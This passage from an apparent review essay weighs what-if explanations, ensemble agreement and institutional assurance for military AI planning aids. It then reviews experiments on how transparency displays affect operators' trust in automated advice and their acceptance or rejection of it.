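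The warning about combat is persuasive, but it has less force for a planning aid that a commander can question at the depot. The best reply to Wood's larger argument uses Wood's own test, whether people can predict what a system will do "given various inputs". The answer to a what-if question shows what the system would do with a particular input, so people can gain a handler's familiarity by asking. This can also be much faster than waiting for experience. If the closure risk stays near 0.1 all season, a commander who only watches the convoy aid will see it choose the valley every day and never learn at what risk it would switch. Seven what-if questions, each halving the remaining range, can locate that risk to within 0.01.

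This reply holds only if the answers come from rerunning the system, since a language model's prediction of its own behaviour may be wrong. It also doesn't answer the part of Wood's argument that a handler has to know when the system will fail as well as what it will do. Learning when it will fail takes experience of results or independent knowledge of the situation. What-if questions are best used as part of a team's training, where operators predict each answer before they see it.

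Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, an essay on the national security site War on the Rocks, doubt that explanation can keep up with the most capable AI, because the more creative a strategy is, the harder it will be for commanders to follow. They compare such strategies to General Grant's 1863 plan to leave his supply lines behind and attack Vicksburg from the rear, which worked even though General Sherman expected it to fail. An AI could offer a comforting explanation for such a plan, but the explanation might have little to do with how the AI found the plan, and nobody could verify it in time during a fast-moving war.

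Commanders can often test a plan without following the reasoning that produced it. Sherman could ask what the army would eat, or what it would do if the enemy blocked the route, without knowing how Grant had thought of the march. Commanders can check a plan's consequences in the same way whether the plan is conventional or strange. But the answers depend on a forward model, which may be least reliable for a plan unlike anything in its data.

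Hill and Blair would instead have several independently developed AIs work on the same problem, much as artillery crews compare independently calculated firing data. Agreement would justify trusting the answer, and a human would step in when the systems disagreed. If the systems really are independent, three that are each right 80 percent of the time will be right 98 percent of the time when they agree on one of two options. But suppose that in a tenth of cases some shared flaw, such as the same false report, makes all three wrong together. If each were still right 80 percent of the time overall, they would be right only 86 percent of the time when they agreed. Shared flaws are likely, given Blandfort and Pawar's finding that language models tend to behave alike.

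Requiring agreement could also block the brilliant, unusual plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to use. Grant's plan, for example, would have been blocked if it had needed Sherman's agreement. When the AIs disagree, the human who steps in has to find out why. What-if questions suit this task well because changing one assumption at a time can show which one causes the disagreement.

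In *Trust in AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that trust depends partly on institutions. They identify five points at which people need an appropriate level of trust: the force's purpose in using the AI, the data, the processing, the outputs and the surrounding organisation. They treat these as factors to multiply, so no trust at one point means no trust overall. They consider the organisation the most difficult point and arguably the most critical. They are also sceptical of explanations, describing an explanation as a story about a decision, which can be compelling without being true.

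One of their examples shows how an institution can restore trust. French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. This gave the soldiers good evidence about the packing in general, without explaining the mechanism.

However, it could not show them which parachute was faulty. In Lee and See's terms, institutional assurance can help calibrate the overall level of trust but offers little resolution. A commander who knows that a competent organisation built and tested the planning aid has good reason to expect about 80 right recommendations in 100, but still has to find the 20 or so wrong ones. Balis and O'Neill want future commanders to understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them, and asking what-if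 questions is one way to do so.

Measuring calibration also needs institutions to record what the aid recommended, what the commander chose and what happened. Even a complete record of real missions doesn't include how rejected plans would have turned out, and a single bad result doesn't prove that the advice was wrong. To find out whether its commanders' trust is calibrated, an armed force therefore needs exercises in which the trainers know which recommendations are wrong.

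## Experiments on explanation, trust and reliance

In some small exercises, mostly with students supervising simulated vehicles, researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. Other experiments only asked people how much they trusted a system. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. In one of the most informative experiments, the group that made the best use of the software's advice reported the lowest trust in it.

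### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort the information that a display can give about an AI system into three levels:

- **Level 1** covers the system's goals, its current state and the action it proposes. For the convoy, this would be "Deliver the supplies by the valley road."
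- **Level 2** covers its reasons, including the constraints it considered: "The valley road is faster on average and puts no vehicles at risk."
- **Level 3** covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are: "Arrival after 4 hours, or after 10 if the bridge is closed, which has a probability of 0.1."

The levels come from a theory of situation awareness in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then understands them, then projects what will happen next, with each step depending on the one before. Chen and colleagues think a display needn't show every level, because an operator with little time may be able to decide from the proposed action and its predicted outcome alone. A what-if answer about the world gives level 3 information about a plan the system didn't choose, while an answer about what the system would do is closer to level 2.

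Chen and colleagues also warn against expecting trust to rise with transparency, because trust should fall if a display reveals that a system is unreliable. Two later experiments from the same laboratory still began with the hypothesis that more transparency would raise trust, at least up to a point.

### Watching a robot

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 college students monitor a simulated ground robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. The students watched the robot move across a map and answered questions about it. They had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment measured felt trust and understanding but not reliance.

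Each group of 15 saw a different display. The first showed the current state of four resources, such as the robot's battery and communications. The second added coloured regions marking dangers and advantages, such as rough ground or possible supporting fire. The third also showed how certain each region was and the predicted state of the robot's resources at the end of the route.

| Average trust, on a scale from 11 to 77 | Before | After |
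|---|---|---|
| Current state | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Current state and regions | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Current state, regions, uncertainty and projections | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only in the second group. The difference in how the three groups changed was just statistically significant (p = 0.045), but no pairwise comparison between groups was significant, and the pattern did not appear on a second trust questionnaire. Boyce and colleagues consider the experiment better suited as a pilot for later work.

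The results on understanding are a little more informative. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, the second group scored 86 percent, the third 79 percent and the first 31 percent, though the first group's display didn't contain the answer. The extra information in the third group's display made no detectable difference on the questions for which Boyce and colleagues compared the second and third groups.

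Boyce and colleagues also asked which parts of the display had been useful. Twelve of the 15 people in the third group named the icon for the robot's current state, and nobody named the projections. The projections may have been poorly designed, or participants may have had no use for them because they couldn't change the robot's route. A commander choosing between two roads has much more reason to look at a prediction.

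Treating the coloured regions as level 2 information is also a problem because the robot followed a path the researchers fixed in advance. The regions described the terrain and couldn't explain a choice between routes.

### Accepting or rejecting a new route

In the first experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people recruited through a university supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, software called RoboLeader suggested another route, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

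RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong. Participants could catch the errors because a commander sent text messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared. They also had to search camera feeds for threats, answer questions and ignore messages meant for other units, so an important message was easy to overlook.

One group of 20 received only the suggestion. Another also received the reason for it, and a third received the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had obtained the information.

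| Average result | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People accepted 54 percent of the wrong suggestions when they were given no reason and 19 percent when they were given one. They accepted right suggestions about as often in both cases (93 percent without a reason and 91 percent with one). The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong suggestions therefore grew from 39 to 72 percentage points.

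This is a large benefit from a short message. Giving the reason probably helped people see what to check. Someone who reads that RoboLeader's suggestion is meant to avoid fog can look for the commander's latest message about fog, which the suggestion alone would not prompt them to do.

Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. A participant who learns that a report is four hours old still has to work out whether the hazard has passed, and some may have given up and accepted the suggestion. A what-if tool could cause the same problem if it showed the age of every input but not whether changing any input would alter the recommendation.

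The trust scores alone would have been misleading. Trust was lowest in the group that caught the most errors and highest in the group that also saw the age of the information. Those two groups differed significantly, but the first two groups did not. Since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, lower trust may well have been more accurate.

In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. This fits the argument by Guo and colleagues that an explanation is less useful to someone who already has the facts. As before, adding the age of the information seemed to make people less critical.

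The first experiment is good evidence that a stated reason can improve reliance, but it gave people time to use the reason. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and then the simulation paused until they decided. That is closer to planning at the depot than to deciding under fire.

### Teams of uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

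Performance and subjective trust rose with transparency, but workload and response times did not. The better performance is encouraging because participants had to combine the software's plan with information from other sources, as a staff officer would. The rise in trust is harder to judge. The software was equally unreliable at every level of transparency, so greater trust was an improvement only if participants had trusted it too little at the start.

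Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, had participants defend a base with a similar team of vehicles. The first display showed the vehicles and proposed routes on a map, the second added the software's reasoning, and the third also showed uncertainties in the plans. Participants performed better and calibrated their trust better with the more transparent displays. They didn't report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. A few extra seconds could matter more in defending a base than in planning a convoy.

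*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two further studies in which trust increased with transparency until the display included uncertainty, and then stopped increasing. An operator who learns that a prediction is uncertain has a reason to trust it less, so designers needn't regard this as a failure.

Jessie Chen, first author of the transparency model, co-authored all the experiments described so far. These experiments share many ideas and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected laboratories would be. A group in Australia has since produced some of the most useful independent evidence.

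### Better use of right advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. The weights of the first three factors changed with each mission. Software called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right on 75 percent of missions. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its suggestion or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they had been right.

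For half of the missions, participants saw only how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. For the other half, they also saw charts of its calculations, including the conditions it had included and their projected effects on each vehicle. If the Recommender had left out rain, the rain symbol would be on the map but not on the chart, so a careful participant could find the mistake.

The researchers also included missions where the Recommender made a mistake that didn't change which vehicle was better, so that participants couldn't simply reject its advice whenever they spotted an error. They had to consider whether the error mattered, as a commander must when a planning aid has a slightly wrong travel time.

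The charts led people to accept right advice more often, decide faster and report less workload and more trust. But people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Their decisions became more accurate overall, and they scored higher on the standard statistical measure of telling right advice from wrong, entirely because they rejected right advice less often.

That is a real gain, but a smaller one than a commander would hope for, because the evidence needed to catch the errors was on the screen. To check it, participants had to compare the map with three charts in under 25 seconds, and some may have taken the detailed charts as a sign that the Recommender had worked properly. Earlier experiments with similar tasks also found that transparency made people more inclined to agree, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In one, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people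 became worse at rejecting wrong advice.

About half of the participants also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence. They had learned that "highly confident" meant a 90 percent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and overall they did no better than people who never saw the labels.

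This is partly because advice labeled 60 percent confident is still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who can't find the error does best by accepting it. The labels had helped in an earlier study of pilots' decisions about icing, where low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could improve their results just by doing the opposite. A commander who sees "60 percent confident" needs some other way to find out whether the advice is wrong.

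*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an attempt to make people check advice more carefully. Participants again accepted or rejected advice about uncrewed vehicles, with low or high transparency. When a participant's trust seemed inappropriate, a message told them to slow down and examine the display. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but the message did not improve accuracy at either level of transparency.

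Reviews of the wider field, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues in 2022, also link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher workload. The Australian researchers cite these reviews and add that experiments with experts in more realistic settings, such as ship navigation and nuclear plant control, have generally found better performance too.

### A contrary result from Army pilots

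In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) instead recommend keeping information about the automation off the screen by default, because they found that showing it increased workload without increasing trust.

The participants were 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator performed four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a moving target and managing fuel. Software estimated the aviator's workload and could take over a task when the estimate became too high.

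Vogl and colleagues varied whether aviators could see an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for taking over a task. They also varied whether the software suggested that the aviator hand over a task or took it without asking. Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations.

The finding about workload is much less secure than the recommendation suggests. Aviators rated their workload almost identically with and without the panel. The reported increase comes mainly from performance measures, and the published averages for those measures point the other way. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of each performance score so that a higher number would mean more workload. With the signs restored, and the two methods of handing over tasks averaged together, the results are:

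| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel visible |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65 | 67 |
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 61 | 61 |
| Understanding of the present situation, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection of what would happen next, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

If the table is labelled correctly, the pilots multitasked better with the panel, and the researchers misread the reversed scores. Otherwise, the original conclusion may stand. The text also reports better projection with the panel hidden, which the averages contradict. Until these conflicts are resolved, the experiment is weak evidence that transparency increases workload.

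When the panel was visible, aviators consistently did worse on questions that tested their understanding, such as which tasks the software had recently controlled. They may have spent time reading the panel instead of following the tasks.

The panel had no significant effect on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.098). Asking before taking over a task did have a significant effect (p = 0.002), but mostly because of where the aviators looked, since Vogl and colleagues counted less time watching an automated task as more trust. Questionnaire ratings of trust hardly changed. The software was designed to score only about 80 percent on most tasks, so an aviator who stopped watching it didn't necessarily have better-calibrated trust.

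Even if the result were secure, it would have little bearing on what-if explanations in planning. The panel explained when the software would take over a task and didn't help the aviators judge a recommendation. They also had to read it while doing several other things. Vogl and colleagues' suggestion that designers provide transparency on demand is still sensible, because it lets operators ask for an explanation when they have time to read it.

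### Explanations that answer a question

All of these displays gave the same kinds of information whether or not anyone wanted it. Winikoff instead tested explanations that answer a particular question. The analysis covered 104 people recruited online, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each.

In every scenario, participants learned what the system had done. One group received no explanation, a second received a full explanation with every factor behind the action, and a third received a contrastive explanation, which covered only why the system chose that action over an alternative. Participants then reported how much they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should, but they never had to rely on it.

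People trusted the robot and the drone more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3 and 3.2 for both with full ones. The medians for people who received no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and their trust did not differ significantly from that of either of the other groups.

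In two of the six scenarios, people who received a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. If so, that would favour contrastive explanations in bigger problems. When Winikoff generated 1,000 random decision structures, the typical contrastive explanation barely changed in length once the full explanation had more than ten factors.

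A short explanation can omit what the reader wanted to know. In one scenario, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, a reason that applied to both methods. Most people preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had been wondering why the robot turned the pancake at all. Winikoff's remedy is to let users name the alternative.

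The experiment can't show whether any of the explanations improved calibration, because both systems were trustworthy. Winikoff could therefore reasonably treat more trust as better, but a persuasive explanation of a mistake might have raised trust just as much. The analysis also excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. This removed careless answers, but it may also have removed people who were unsure about the system, and such a study should measure that uncertainty too.

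Winikoff's results show that explanations do not always make people more favourable to a system. An earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, found that people who received explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendation. The researchers suspected that the explanations had repeated what people already knew.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers call very different things "transparency", and there is no reason to expect these to have the same effect. Wright and colleagues stated the reason for a suggestion, Boyce and colleagues marked hazards on a map, and Vogl and colleagues displayed an estimate of the aviator's own workload.

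The displays also tended to add several kinds of information at once. Boyce and colleagues added projections and uncertainty together, so if the projections helped and the uncertainty confused people, the two effects could have cancelled out. The Australian charts combined reasons with projected effects. Neither experiment shows how useful the projections were on their own, although projections are the main content of many what-if answers.

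The most important difference may be how hard it was to find an error. In the convoy experiment, the reason given was a single fact that the commander's messages could contradict, and people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions. In the Australian experiment, people had to check a calculation with several parts, and they accepted as many wrong suggestions as before. The convoy planning aid could make both kinds of error. An operator could check "The hill road is better because the bridge is closed" with one call to the engineers, but an error in the expected number of lost vehicles is hard to find, even if the screen shows the entire calculation.

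If this is right, a what-if answer should help most when it reduces a complicated calculation to a fact the operator can check, such as "The valley road stays ahead unless the chance of a closed bridge exceeds 0.5." With a chart of every term in both scores, the operator still has to do the calculation. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

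The effect of an explanation also depends on how readily the operator already accepts advice. People who reject too much good advice can improve by becoming more willing to agree, as the Australian students did, but the same change would worsen the decisions of people who already accept almost everything. An average over both groups could show no effect even though the explanation had changed everyone's behavior.

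### Operators who ask their own questions

In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues wanted interfaces to let operators compare several solutions in a "what if" mode, but the experiments based on their model didn't test this. Researchers varied what a display contained, and participants had no choice over it. Winikoff's participants didn't choose the questions either. The aviators could adjust some of the automation's settings when the panel was visible, but doing so changed the real system, so they weren't exploring a hypothetical change.

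Krarup and colleagues' planner and Li and colleagues' evacuation simulator let people ask their own questions, but neither study measured whether people followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones.

Choosing their own what-if questions could help commanders who have fresh news from the river, but harm those who only want confirmation. Researchers could separate the value of asking from the value of the answers by pairing operators. The first operator would question the planning aid freely before accepting or rejecting its advice. The second would see the same recommendation, questions and answers without having chosen the questions. A third group would see only the recommendation. If the first operators caught more errors than their partners without rejecting more good advice, asking would be valuable in itself. If the partners did just as well, any benefit would come from the answers,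 and a planning aid could show the most useful ones to everyone without waiting for a question.
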